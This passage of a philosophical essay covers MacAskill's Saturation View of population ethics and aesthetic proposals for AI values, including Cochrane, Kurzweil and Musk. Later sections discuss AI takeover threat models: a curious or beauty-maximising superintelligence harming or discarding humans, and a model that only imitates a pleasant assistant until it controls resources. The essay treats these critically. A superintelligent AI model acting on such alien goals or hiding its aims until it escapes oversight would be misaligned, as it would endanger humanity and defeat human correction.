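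MacAskill considers whether the preference for Variety is a mistake. Variety is usually useful, because it helps people learn and explore, and anyone unsure what is valuable has a reason to hedge by making several kinds of thing. He still finds Homogeneity worse after setting these reasons aside. He imagines a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything people have yet felt, which never happens because all the resources go to another moment that is very slightly better. He thinks this would be a tremendous loss. He also points out that the original *David* was worth more than any replica, and that reaching the South Pole was a greater achievement the first time than the thousandth.

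MacAskill's best argument starts with a single life. Most people who could live for an extremely long time would want many different wonderful experiences rather than the best one repeated for ever, even if they could never get bored. He argues that if variety is good within a life, it is probably good across lives too. A hedonist can reply that the preference for variety is irrational even within one life, and MacAskill accepts that his view won't persuade people who think Homogeneity is the best possible future.

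### Lighting up the map

The Saturation View treats possible experiences as points on a map, with similar experiences close together. MacAskill calls the points *types*. Two experiences differ in type if they differ in, say, mood, complexity, content or the senses involved. An experience's type does not include how good the experience is for the person who has it.

Forethought's draft compares the map to a colour wheel in a dark room, with a tiny lamp above every point. Each good experience sends current to the lamp above its own type and to the lamps nearby, in proportion to its welfare. The total current at a point is its *intensity*, and the resulting brightness is its *illumination*. Extra current always makes a lamp brighter, but by less and less, and no lamp can exceed a maximum brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness of the wheel, minus a similar total for bad experiences.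 For the good experiences alone, the formula is

*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*(*s*)) d*s*

Here *I*(*s*) is the intensity at the point *s*. The saturation function φ converts this intensity into an illumination between 0 and 1, and *C*(*s*) is the value the point provides when fully lit.

On this view, the second instance of an experience adds almost as much as the first, and the region begins to fill up only after a great many instances. The same happens with near-copies, because they occupy almost the same region. A steward therefore gains nothing by changing the shade of blue in the background. It could gain from such a change if an exact duplicate of a mind added no experience but a slightly altered one did.

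MacAskill illustrates the view with a three-by-three map of nine cells. The eight outer cells represent types of experience with substantial welfare, and the centre is for experiences that are barely good or barely bad. An experience in an outer cell divides its welfare equally between its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. An experience in the middle of an edge therefore lights six cells, and one in a corner lights four. Barely good experiences light only the centre. The saturation function is φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives half the maximum brightness and an intensity of 3 gives three-quarters.

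Suppose a steward can produce a total welfare of 600. If the steward puts it all into one edge type, six cells receive an intensity of 100 each, and the world is worth 6 × 100/101, or about 5.94. If the steward divides it equally among the eight outer types, each type gets 75. Each corner type sends 18.75 to each of its four cells, and each edge type sends 12.5 to each of its six. The total intensity is then 125 in the centre, 43.75 in each corner cell and 75 in each edge cell. The illuminations are about 0.992, 0.978 and 0.987, so the world is worth 0.992 + 4 × 0.978 + 4 × 0.987, or about 8.85.

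| How the steward uses its resources | Total welfare | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One edge type | 600 | 5.94 |
| One corner type | 600 | 3.97 |
| Eight outer types equally | 600 | 8.85 |
| Eight outer types equally | 20 | 6.04 |
| Barely good experiences only | any amount | less than 1 |

A world with only one type is always worth less than 6, however many copies it contains. A varied world with a total welfare of 20 is worth slightly more than 6. But variety hardly matters when there is very little welfare. With a total of 0.6, a world with only the edge type is worth 0.545 and the varied world is worth 0.558.

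The nine-cell map makes copies seem to lose their value sooner than they would in the full theory. In that theory, one experience covers only a minute part of the map, and MacAskill suggests that covering most of it might take trillions of trillions of different forms of life. He also prefers a saturation function that stays almost linear until a region is very full. The Saturation View would then agree closely with the total view in ordinary choices, but the two would diverge for a steward with billions of galaxies.

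### Barely good lives and long shots

Parfit argued for the Repugnant Conclusion in steps that each seem harmless. In the first world, everyone has an excellent life. In the second, those people are slightly better off, and there are also a vast number of additional people whose lives are barely good. The second world doesn't seem worse than the first. In the third, everyone has equal welfare and the average is a little higher than in the second, which seems better. But so many people were added that everyone in the third world has a life that is barely good.

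The Saturation View accepts the addition but rejects the levelling, because levelling leaves most of the nine-cell map unlit. Barely good experiences light only the centre, so a world that contains nothing else is worth less than 1, while a varied world of excellent experiences can approach 9. MacAskill suggests that people go wrong because the principle behind levelling ignores variety, and he notes that Parfit's own repugnant world, in which people listen to Muzak and eat potatoes, is very monotonous. Livermore had made a similar suggestion, observing that the philosopher David Heyd described the repugnant world as "swarming", a word that suggests sameness as well as poor lives.

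However, variety alone would not block the conclusion. If barely good experiences could be as varied as excellent ones, enough of them would cover the whole map. Livermore allows that, on his theory, a large population with extraordinarily varied lives that are only just worth living might be better than a small population with excellent lives. The Saturation View rules this out with an extra assumption, *low-welfare confinement*, which limits how much of the map's value barely good experiences can ever provide.

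MacAskill defends the assumption partly by arguing that some experiences, such as a flash of creative insight or a sense of the sublime, can't be only just worth having, although a bicycle ride can. This is plausible, and it would matter to anyone who values beauty. He also argues that the range of barely positive welfare is tiny, so the variety within it is probably small too. This is harder to accept because he has said that welfare is not part of an experience's type, so a narrow range of welfare could still contain a wide range of types.

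The defence is weaker if the view is applied to whole lives. A life of ecstasies and agonies that almost cancel out can be barely worth living and still include every kind of experience. MacAskill therefore prefers to apply the view to experiences instead. He accepts that an enormous population with such "rollercoaster" lives could then be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, and doesn't find this repugnant.

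He also uses the view against fanaticism, which here means preferring a minute chance of an astronomically good outcome to the certainty of a very good one. The total view seems to require fanaticism. Suppose a steward is sure of a wonderful future but could exchange it for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten times as much welfare. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. But after 50,000 such trades, the chance of getting anything at all is about 2 in 10²².

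On the Saturation View, the trades stop being worthwhile when the map is nearly full, because ten times as much welfare would add almost no light. More generally, a guaranteed outcome of value *V* is better than any gamble whose chance of success is less than *V* divided by the greatest possible value. In the nine-cell model, a guaranteed 5.94 is better than any gamble with less than a 66 per cent chance of success. This assumes that each point has a maximum brightness and that the map as a whole can provide only a finite amount of value.

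An upper limit on value protects against fanaticism only if the guaranteed outcome is a reasonable fraction of that limit. If filling the Milky Way with wonderful lives achieved one trillionth of the maximum value, a steward should still give it up for a one in 500 billion chance of a nearly perfect universe.

### Does anyone gain from variety?

A reader of MacAskill's newsletter suggested that a better theory of welfare might make the new theory unnecessary. If relationships are part of a good life, and a friendship with your own copy is worth less than one with somebody different, then copying one happy person won't maximise welfare. The steward would have to copy whole communities, as in the earlier example of the villages. The reader did not think endless copies of an improved Earth were obviously worse than a more varied future.

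Livermore's colonies test whether such copying is a loss, because their inhabitants have friends, families and neighbours who differ from one another. Someone who prefers the Unique Plan therefore can't explain that preference by the colonists' relationships, while anyone who sees nothing wrong with the Identical Plan can probably do without a separate value of variety.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a more direct objection, which MacAskill reports in the newsletter. Turning Homogeneity into Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Suppose that everyone has a welfare of 100, and a steward changes half the population into new kinds of people with a welfare of 99. The Saturation View can count this as an improvement. Livermore's theory has the same implication, and he compares it to the familiar complaint that egalitarians should welcome making the rich poorer even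 when it helps nobody.

MacAskill replies that the objection would rule out too much. If a world can be better only by being better for someone, then nature, art and knowledge also have no value apart from their benefits to people. He also returns to the comparison with a single life. Someone who chooses a varied life gives some of her moments less than the best possible experience, and it would be odd to object on their behalf. He suggests that, morally, we may all be living one life.

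The first reply is effective against people who already value art or nature for its own sake, but a strict welfarist will accept that neither has such value. The second requires an assumption that most people will reject. Nobody can complain on behalf of a single moment in a person's life, because that person gains from the variety of her whole life. But unless different people really are parts of one life, nobody gains in the same way from the variety of the whole universe. Rawls made this objection to adding up welfare across people.

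MacAskill's newsletter also describes a case in which people do gain from variety. If everyone in a rich future separately chose the best life for themselves, they might all choose much the same life, even though they would prefer a varied universe. They could then all be better off if they agreed that different groups would live differently. Variety would be a public good, like clean air, and promoting it would be consistent with the Pareto principle. But this argument applies only if people care about variety, and a steward could design them not to.

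Another commenter, Vitalik, worried about inequality. If a billion people have equally good and similar lives, it may be better to give any extra resources to a few people who could live like tycoons, because nobody lives that way yet. This effect can be strong in the nine-cell model. If the world starts with a welfare of 600 in the type at the middle of the top edge, six more units for that type add about 0.0006 to the world's value. Six units for the opposite type, at the middle of the bottom edge, add about 1.5, more than 2,500 times as much.

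MacAskill accepts that the view can favour inequality, but only when the extra resources produce a different kind of experience. Making someone richer without changing the kinds of experience she has adds no variety, and if variety is held fixed, the view never favours inequality for its own sake. He also gives the concern about inequality as a reason to count experiences rather than whole lives. If lives counted, the view would favour helping eccentrics over people with common kinds of life, even when the eccentrics were already better off. Most ordinary people have a wide range of experiences, so counting experiences reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

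### Suffering that stops counting

If a variety of joys makes a world better, a variety of tortures might make it worse. MacAskill compares a hell in which everyone suffers a different torture with one that contains only copies of the first hell's worst-off victim. He has a weak intuition that the varied hell is worse. Baum and Owe, who considered three people in excruciating pain in the capsule, tentatively agreed. Livermore thinks suffering is equally bad whether it is common or rare, so he would count variety only among good experiences. MacAskill allows for a version of his view that treats all suffering as a single type, so that varied tortures are no worse than repeated ones.

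That change would not solve a more serious problem, which Forethought's draft calls "cheap suffering". If suffering saturates as happiness does, once there is enough of one kind, adding more of it makes almost no difference to the value of the world. Suppose one edge type in the nine-cell model already contains a total suffering of about six million. Each of its six cells is then within a millionth of the worst possible level, so any further amount of this suffering lowers the value of the world by less than 0.000006. One barely good experience with a welfare of 0.005 raises that value by almost 0.005. On this view, a steward should therefore accept a trillion more tortures of the same kind in return for that one experience.

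MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view. The obvious remedy, applying saturation only to happiness and letting suffering add up without limit, would let a large enough number of very slightly bad lives outweigh any amount of bliss. Fanaticism would also return in a negative form, because a steward would have to give up a nearly certain utopia to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough amount of suffering.

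He argues that any theory with a limit on badness faces a similar problem if it also requires maximising expected value. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be empty or already full of suffering. You can do nothing, or choose an option that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it is full. Under any such theory, the second option can be the right choice. This is a fair criticism of rival theories, but it doesn't make the tortures more acceptable. Placing the limit extremely far away would make such cases rare, though a steward with 20 billion galaxies is more likely than anyone else to face them.

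### A universe that already has everything

The Saturation View also faces the objection about the Egyptians, because how much value a new life adds depends on which experiences have already occurred, including those of ancient people and distant aliens. MacAskill thinks this is less absurd than it was for Hurka's theory, because other populations matter only if their experiences are close to ours on the map. He argues that if perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, it would be natural to think that making something new was more valuable.

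The newsletter reader pointed out that if the universe is infinite and sufficiently varied, every possible type of experience already occurs infinitely often, so on the Saturation View nothing anyone did could make the world better. Infinite worlds are also a problem for the total view, since adding a happy person to an infinite sum leaves it unchanged. But someone who thinks each life's value is independent of the others can still say that a local change is good. On the Saturation View, however, the value of that change depends on everything else that exists.

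Forethought had anticipated the problem in its draft and admitted that we may well live in such a world. The draft offers two responses. One is to accept that a fully lit universe can't be improved. The other is to measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. Even a region with infinite intensity then falls short of full brightness by an infinitely small amount, so another good life still makes the world very slightly better. MacAskill leans towards the second.

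It preserves the idea that good deeds make a difference, but it may lose the preference for variety. Suppose aliens have already given every cell of the nine-cell map an intensity of a million. A steward with a welfare of 600 to distribute adds about six ten-billionths to the value of the world whether it uses one type or all eight, and the two amounts differ by only a few thousandths of one per cent. If making copies produces even one per cent more welfare, the steward should make copies. The same holds in an infinite universe where every type is equally common, so a theory designed to avoid monoculture would recommend it. The steward would have a reason to make particular types only if they were rarer than others.

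In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or affect, and asks what we would hope was there for its own sake. He expects us to hope for life over bare rock, for reefs and forests over microbes, and for creatures that make art, tell jokes and disagree about ethics. He offers this to bring out a judgement that readers already share, not as an argument.

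Schwitzgebel's question can be extended to repetition, which is not the subject of his essay. If we learned that infinitely many planets exactly like the one we hoped for already existed elsewhere, most people would presumably still hope that this one was alive and not a bare rock, and would think the difference mattered more than infinitesimally. If so, much of the variety we value is variety within a place, among creatures who live together. A steward could provide that on every planet, even if they all had the same design.

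### Who draws the map?

MacAskill admits that he chose much of the theory's structure because of the verdicts it implies. He treats types, distances and the reach of each experience as devices for ranking worlds, and leaves open whether they correspond to any independent fact about similarity. One of his arguments for low-welfare confinement is that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant, so any variety in a world of barely good lives can't be worth having.

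Philosophers normally do ethics this way, adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together, and the total view also owes much of its appeal to the verdicts it gives in simple cases. One idea, the declining value of near-copies, helps the Saturation View with several problems at once, which counts in its favour. That idea leads directly to the preference for Variety over Homogeneity, but blocking the Repugnant Conclusion also requires confinement, and blocking fanaticism requires a limit on the value of the whole map. Someone who doesn't already reject the Repugnant Conclusion and fanaticism has little reason to accept these added assumptions.

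A steward would need the map itself, and the verdicts that MacAskill relies on don't determine it. He suggests in his newsletter that a future full of joyful and very diverse human lives might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, because it would lack alien and artificial forms of experience. Whether that is so depends on what share of the map's total value comes from human-like experiences. If the share is 90 per cent, a future of happy and varied human descendants could be nearly ideal. If it is 1 per cent, the same future would miss almost all of the value, and the steward should give most of the cosmos to minds whose pleasures no human could recognise. On either map, Variety is better than Homogeneity, and barely good lives can be confined to a small region.

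## Arguments for an AI that puts beauty first

The population theories give beauty no special place. On the Saturation View, an hour with a great painting is one good experience among many, and the steward should also fill the cosmos with friendship, jokes and bicycle rides. The philosopher Tom Cochrane, by contrast, argues that only aesthetic value can give us a positive view of the universe as a whole. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected evolution, including the evolution of machines, to move towards greater beauty, and Elon Musk wants AI to appreciate beauty. A person could accept Cochrane's claim about value and reject the other two, which are about machines, or the reverse.

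### Seeing the whole world as good

Cochrane begins *The Aesthetic Value of the World* (2021) with the problem of evil. He thinks that nobody can rid the world of evil, and that morality can't reconcile us to a world that contains it. He wants to give atheists as well as believers a reason not to despair. According to Cochrane's summary of his work, *Aesthetic Value*, everything in the world can have positive aesthetic value. One way to set out his argument is this:

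1. Practical and moral values depend on what is good for someone, such as a person or a community.
2. When people value a thing aesthetically, they regard it as simply good.
3. Everything in the world can be valuable in this way, either by itself or together with other things.
4. Not everything can have positive practical or moral value, because some suffering does nobody any good.
5. So only aesthetic value can give us a plausible positive view of the universe as a whole.

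Step 3 is less surprising than it sounds, because Cochrane counts much more than beauty as aesthetic value. His main kinds are beauty, sublimity, drama, tragedy and comedy, and he also discusses the cute, the uncanny and the horrific. A swamp that isn't beautiful may be uncanny, and a badly run office may be funny. Something with no appeal of its own may contribute to a larger scene, as the dark patches do in Augustine's picture.

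Step 1 is easier to doubt. In *Aesthetic values are distal versions of practical values*, Cochrane separates aesthetic value from practical and moral value by whether something is "simply good" or good for me or my community. But a stranger's recovery from an illness may also seem simply good. Cochrane could reply that the recovery is good because it is good for the stranger, whereas a mountain can be good without being good for anyone. This does separate the two kinds of value, but it also explains why the aesthetic view of the world is so positive. That view leaves out the people for whom things are bad, so an earthquake can look magnificent to someone who isn't thinking about the people under the rubble.

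The conclusion also doesn't establish the proposal's third premise, that beauty outweighs other goods. A woman could love the universe as a whole and still spend her life campaigning against torture. She might put aesthetic value first when judging whether the world is worthwhile, but moral value first when deciding what to do. Cochrane seems to want some limit of this kind, since he doesn't fully endorse the title an editor gave his popular article on the subject and would have preferred "When aesthetic value has priority".

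### Rewards at a distance

Cochrane explains aesthetic value by its evolutionary origins. He argues that people have practical drives, such as those for power, knowledge and social attachment, and that they also evolved to enjoy merely perceiving or contemplating things that look likely to satisfy those drives. He calls aesthetic values *distal* versions of practical values because they reward us at a distance. A storm looks powerful, and watching it gives us a sense of power although we have gained none. A beautiful form looks easy to understand. A tragic hero looks like someone we would want as a friend. These pleasures helped our ancestors by drawing them towards things worth having.

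Cochrane's theory fits neither the object version nor the experience version of the proposal. He holds that no value exists independently of beings who value things, so a universe without minds would have no aesthetic value, however lovely its mountains were. But he also holds that people value the symphony itself and not necessarily their experience of it, just as parents value their children and not merely the experience of having them. If people value real symphonies and real mountains, a steward that gave them only the matching experiences would not be giving them what they value.

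A thing's history can also affect its value. G. E. Moore thought intrinsic value depends only on a thing's internal properties. Cochrane prefers the term "final value" for the value a thing has for its own sake, which can depend on its context. Valuing a mountain for its own sake may partly involve understanding the tectonic forces that made it. An identical mountain built by a steward might therefore be less valuable. Robert Elliot made the same objection to restored wildernesses.

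Each aesthetic value also involves what Cochrane calls an essential tension. In beauty, unity competes with complexity. In the sublime, the thrill of power competes with the object's hostility to our senses or imagination. A greater challenge can bring a greater reward, until the mind can't meet it. The reward for spotting something easy to know can grow when the thing is hard to take in, because a complex form that still fits together promises more knowledge than a simple one.

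The different values also interfere with each other, as when a joke ruins a sublime moment. A steward therefore couldn't maximise all of them in one object or experience. It would need some places for awe and others for laughter, so this theory supports some variety without assuming that variety is good in itself.

Cochrane points out that one person's distal valuing doesn't impede another's. If Ada eats an apple, Ben can't eat it, but they can both admire the tree. This is attractive for anyone planning a large future, because a trillion minds could value the same nebula without using it up. But if Ada wants the nebula left alone and Ben wants it rebuilt as a spiral, they can't both get what they want.

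On Cochrane's view, the steward might not need to build much. If everything already has positive aesthetic value, the universe is worthwhile as it stands, and people mainly need to learn to see that value. Cochrane denies that this view is passive, because curiosity leads people to look for new kinds of value and new ways to engage with the world. He also offers the artist's life as a model of the good life. A steward that agreed with him would have more reason to create artists and leave them materials than to make the artworks itself.

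Raval (2023), in *An Axiology of Aesthetics for Existential Risk*, applies an aesthetic theory to the survival of humanity. Raval asks what good the world should continue to exist for, and says that most writers on existential risk either leave this open or answer that the good is individual wellbeing. Raval argues that reflection on the question points to an aesthetic way of valuing things, and from there to an objective and transcendent good, whereas Cochrane thinks that value depends on valuers. Raval also argues that the aesthetic account would arouse more passion for the world than utilitarianism does. It might, but people can also be passionate about a mistaken view. And someone can want the world to continue without wanting to maximise its beauty, just as someone can want to save a cathedral from fire without wanting to build as many cathedrals as possible.

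### When horrors are sublime

If everything can have positive aesthetic value, then so can a massacre. A few days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the composer Karlheinz Stockhausen called them the greatest work of art ever. He also called them a crime, because the victims had not agreed to take part, and later said the press had distorted his remarks. Most people were appalled, but Cochrane's theory may not imply that the aesthetic judgement was false. Cochrane thinks that a sublime object first threatens our sense of self, for example by making us fear annihilation, and that we then recreate its power in imagination and feel powerful ourselves. A burning skyscraper could have this effect on a distant viewer.

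One way to avoid this result is to define the sublime partly in moral terms. *Rethinking the sublime*, an essay on whether there can be an aesthetics of terrorism, observes that theories of the sublime since Kant have traditionally rested on moral reasoning. On such a theory, a murderous attack might fail to be sublime however impressive it looked. But the essay also argues that ideology motivates many efforts to deny that terrorism can be sublime, and it draws on Nietzsche for an alternative to Kant.

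Cochrane instead defends autonomism, the view that aesthetic and moral judgements are independent. A moral defect is not automatically an aesthetic defect, so the attack may be sublime. By the same reasoning, being sublime does not excuse the attack, and someone who sees its terrible grandeur should still try to prevent it.

Autonomism is a good answer for a spectator, such as a historian who is moved by the grandeur of a battle and wishes it had never happened. But a steward has to decide whether to have the battle, and autonomism has no rule for combining the aesthetic and moral judgements when they conflict. If the aesthetic judgement takes priority, the steward should stage a real war. If it refuses because the moral judgement takes priority, it isn't putting beauty first.

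Tragedy raises a similar problem. Cochrane thinks its reward comes from the tension between our sympathy with a character and the character's suffering or flaws. Nietzsche too thought that suffering could contribute to beauty itself, and not just be a harm we accept to get it. But the character can be fictional. An audience can experience Antigone's tragedy without the actress being harmed, so a steward could fill galaxies with tragic plays without causing any real deaths.

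The substitution works less well if people find true stories more moving than invented ones. Suppose each spectator gets a reward of 10 from a play and 12 from a real catastrophe that kills a thousand people. With ten billion spectators, causing the catastrophe instead of staging the play adds 20 billion units of reward, or 20 million for each death. A maximiser that cared only about aesthetic reward would need no other reason to cause it. It could also tell the audience that the play was a recording of real events, unless it had some independent reason to value truth.

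Another objection to Cochrane is that taste is too subjective to outweigh suffering. He replies that aesthetic values come from evolved drives that all human beings share. This explains why people's tastes overlap, but not why a pleasure that evolved to lead us towards useful things should count for more than a child's pain. His account also doesn't apply to a superintelligence, because a machine didn't evolve from ancestors who needed food and friends.

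### Kurzweil and the direction of evolution

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil described evolution as a movement towards greater complexity, elegance, knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love. Religious traditions describe God as having all of these without limit. He concluded that evolution moves towards this conception of God without ever reaching it. Kurzweil divided the history of the universe into six epochs. In the last epoch, intelligence spreads from Earth and turns ordinary matter and energy into computing substrate, so that the universe "wakes up".

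According to this argument, nobody needs to instruct a superintelligence to value beauty, because the process that produced us will continue in the same direction. But natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. Tapeworms have lost their guts, and fish that live in dark caves have often lost their eyes. Few people would say that these simplifications made the animals more beautiful.

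Evolution sometimes produces beauty for its own sake, or something close to it. Darwin thought that peacocks have splendid tails because peahens prefer them, and peahens' preferences decide which males have offspring. When companies develop AI, engineers and customers do the selecting, so the result depends on what they reward. For example, engineers who rewarded image generators for high aesthetic scores often ended up with less varied pictures.

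Even if the trend is real, that doesn't show we should continue it. If the universe had been growing uglier for billions of years, nobody would take this as a reason to make it uglier still. Kurzweil presumably welcomes the trend because he already thinks beauty, knowledge and love are good. His list also includes more than the proposal's does, so a superintelligence that maximised beauty at the expense of love would depart from the trend he describes.

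### Musk's three values

In an interview with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath in November 2025, Musk named truth, beauty and curiosity as the three most important things for AI. He thought that forcing an AI to believe falsehoods could drive it insane, because it would draw bad conclusions from them, and that curiosity would make it want to know more about reality. He said little about beauty except that people know it when they see it.

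Adding truth improves on beauty alone. A steward that cared about truth would have a reason not to put people in Nozick's machine or pass off a play as a real disaster. But the three values can conflict. A steward might learn most about an icy moon by cutting it in half, which would satisfy its curiosity but spoil the moon's beauty. Musk gave no rule for such cases. The list also includes nothing about caring for anyone, whereas Moore usually ranked affection above the enjoyment of beauty.

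Musk relies on curiosity to fill this gap. He argued in the interview that a curious AI would find it more interesting to see humanity continue than to exterminate us, and that Mars, which is basically a lot of rocks, is less interesting than Earth. He had made a similar argument in 2023, when he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe us out, because we are an interesting part of it. People could hunt down every chimpanzee, he said, but we are glad that chimpanzees exist and try to protect their habitats.

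The chimpanzees are not a very reassuring example. People have cleared much of their forest, and for decades scientists who found them fascinating infected them with human diseases. An experimenter may be most interested in a creature when it is dying of something new. Scott Alexander replied to Musk in 2023 that scientists are curious about fruit flies too, and that this curiosity usually harms the flies.

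An AI that valued us for being interesting also wouldn't need very many of us. If it wanted to know what proportion of people dream in colour, a random sample of 10,000 would usually give the answer to within one percentage point, and a million would give it to within a tenth of a point. Asking all eight billion of us would remove only that last tenth of a point of uncertainty, which is a weak reason to leave us the planet. Some facts depend on the whole population, such as how a world economy behaves or what a crowd of strangers will invent next. An AI that found each person's biography interesting would have a reason to keep everybody, but it might also want to see how the same people would turn out in worse circumstances.

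A supporter of Musk could answer that an AI would lose almost nothing by leaving us Earth's sunlight, which is only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. Even a faint interest in humanity might be enough. Yudkowsky considered this kind of argument in 2024 and replied that a billionaire, however rich, won't hand a stranger 77 dollars unless he wants to. A curious AI, unlike the billionaire, would want something from Earth. But while Musk compares people with rocks, the AI would compare them with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy. It would be surprising if the most interesting option turned out to be eight billion human beings living as they please.

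Yudkowsky and Soares make a related objection to Musk's plan in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think humans are not the most efficient way to produce truths, so an AI that wanted truth would not keep us for that purpose. They also deny that anyone knows how to give an AI a particular desire. If they are right about that, a better list of three values would not help much.

Someone who wants humans to survive would do better to ask for an AI that cares about humans. Such an AI is also hard to build, but success would keep humans alive. An AI successfully built to value curiosity or beauty would preserve us only if nothing else turned out to be more curious or beautiful than we are.

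### Whether wisdom leads to beauty

Perhaps any sufficiently intelligent mind would come to love beauty without being designed to. An early version of this idea appears in Plato's *Symposium*, where the priestess Diotima describes a lover who begins with one beautiful body, learns to love all beautiful bodies, then souls, laws and knowledge, and finally sees beauty itself. At each stage, the lover's understanding grows along with their love. In a modern version, a superintelligence would also be superwise, and would therefore see that beauty is worth pursuing.

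The argument has three premises: the goodness of beauty is a fact, like a fact of mathematics; a superintelligence would discover this fact, as it would other difficult ones; and anyone who really understands that something is good will want it. Cochrane would reject the first premise, at least if the fact is supposed to exist independently of valuing beings, although Raval and the early Moore might accept it. The third premise is doubtful even if the first two are true.

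Some people understand music without wanting it. In 2014 Ernest Mas-Herrero and colleagues in Barcelona studied people who get almost no pleasure from music. They enjoyed other rewards, such as winning money, and could easily identify the emotion a piece expressed. More information about music would probably not have made them enjoy it.

A supporter of the argument can say that such people don't fully understand music, because full understanding includes feeling its appeal. This makes the third part true almost by definition, but it weakens the second. If understanding beauty requires a certain kind of feeling, a superintelligence could surpass us in science, planning and persuasion without having that feeling, and so without loving beauty.

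Bostrom made a similar distinction in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which set out the orthogonality thesis that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allowed that there might be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being. Even then, an agent could be extremely intelligent in his sense without being fully rational, and its skill at planning would still make it dangerous.

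The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple agent can't aim at something too complicated for it to represent, and an agent whose goal is to become stupid won't stay intelligent for long. These exceptions don't help the argument from wisdom, because indifference to beauty doesn't seem to prevent a mind from being intelligent.

However, the thesis is only about which minds are possible. It rules out the claim that a superintelligence must love beauty, but not the claim that one probably will, because the process that produces a superintelligence might favour certain goals. Bostrom himself suggested that people might predict a superintelligence's goals from its designers' intentions, or from the human mind if it began as a copy of one.

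Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic about the goals an AI is likely to have. They think that developers grow AIs by training and do not choose what the AIs come to want, so those wants will be strange. Evolution, they point out, shaped people to seek energy-rich food, but people then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides no energy. An AI that trainers reward for pleasing people might likewise end up wanting something only distantly related to pleased people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence with such wants to use the universe for its own purposes, leaving a future without beauty or joy.

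Cochrane's theory fits surprisingly well with theirs. If he is right, the love of beauty began when evolution rewarded people for noticing signs of useful things, and people then pursued the signs for their own sake. Training might leave an AI with tastes in a similar way, but they would depend on what the training rewarded. A system that had to find patterns quickly might come to delight in elegant theorems, because they look knowable. It need not have anything like our drive for social attachment, so it might find no beauty in *King Lear*. Such an AI would have an aesthetic sense, but a galaxy arranged to satisfy it could seem barren to everyone else.

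The analogy with evolution has limits. Our ancestors never saw a description of what evolution was selecting for, whereas developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, including most of what people have written about beauty. They also test the models and change the training when they dislike the results. Language models are therefore more likely to have some human-like tastes than an AI that learned only from playing chess. Grace and Yudkowsky disagree on several main points, including whether such tastes would survive in a much more powerful system.

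### What current models talk about

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's behaviour and safety, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its researchers had let two copies of Claude talk to each other with very little instruction. In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. Most of the conversations later turned to gratitude and cosmic unity, sometimes with phrases in Sanskrit, strings of emoji, or nearly empty messages. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not trained the models to behave this way.

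The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations of 30 turns each, an average of about 96 times per conversation. "Eternal" appeared in all but one. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. In tests where the model had a task to carry out, including harmful tasks, about 13 per cent of conversations also reached the blissful state within 50 turns.

The models' drift towards spiritual talk when left to themselves might encourage someone who expects intelligence to lead to beauty, but a small bias can produce the same result. Alexander suggested in 2025 that Claude leans slightly towards spiritual talk, and that each copy responds to the other's lean by going a little further. If one word in a thousand is spiritual at the start, and each message contains 15 per cent more such words than the last, the figure after thirty steps is about 66 in a thousand. With an initial lean towards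 another subject, such as cricket, the same feedback might have filled the conversations with that subject instead.

The conversations also don't show that the models felt bliss, since a model can write about ecstasy without feeling it. Supporters of the variety version who hoped to see what an AI would do with its freedom should worry that so many of the conversations ended the same way.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes, asked which they preferred, and looked for a set of scores that would predict the choices. Larger models tended to choose more consistently. No developer would have wanted some of the preferences they found. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it valued lives in some countries far more than lives in others. Forcing a choice can make a slight preference look like a strong one, but the result suggests that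 training can give a model consistent preferences by accident.

That study's main results were not about beauty. To find out whether a model cares about beauty, researchers would have to see what it gives up for it. They could ask it to divide a budget between a hospital and a garden at different prices, and check whether rewording the question changes its answers. A model that chooses the garden only when it is free is in the same position as Baum and Owe, who would fill the capsule with a cup, a ball and a shoe.

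Even consistent answers would be weak evidence about a superintelligence. Models learn from human writing how a thoughtful person talks about gardens, and companies then train them to behave like a pleasant assistant. A model might give the same answers because it cares about gardens or because it is imitating an assistant that would give them. Both explanations predict the same answers while the model is only talking, but they could predict different behaviour once a much more capable system controls real resources and no longer depends on anyone's approval.

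These preferences could also change before a superintelligence exists. Developers can retrain a model to sound less spiritual or to choose hospitals over gardens, and a superintelligence may come from training methods that nobody uses yet. Today's conversations are therefore some evidence of what human writing and current training produce, but very little evidence of where greater intelligence would lead without them.

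## Suffering, moral disagreement and dividing the cosmos

If developers could make a superintelligence love beauty and rich experience, they would still have to decide what it may sacrifice for those ends and who has a say.

### A small miserable fraction

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion lived in agony, there would be 10¹⁶ minds in agony, about 85,000 times the number of people who have ever lived. Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. This star would be an example of the outcome they fear even if all its other minds were listening to wonderful music.

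Classical utilitarians treat happiness and suffering as symmetrical, so they might accept the agony if so much joy were impossible without it. Other people give suffering more weight. If a miserable life is *b* times as bad as a happy life is good, a cosmos containing both is better than an empty one as long as the share of miserable lives is below 1/(1 + *b*).

| How bad a miserable life is, compared with how good a happy life is | Miserable share that makes the cosmos no better than an empty one |
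|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
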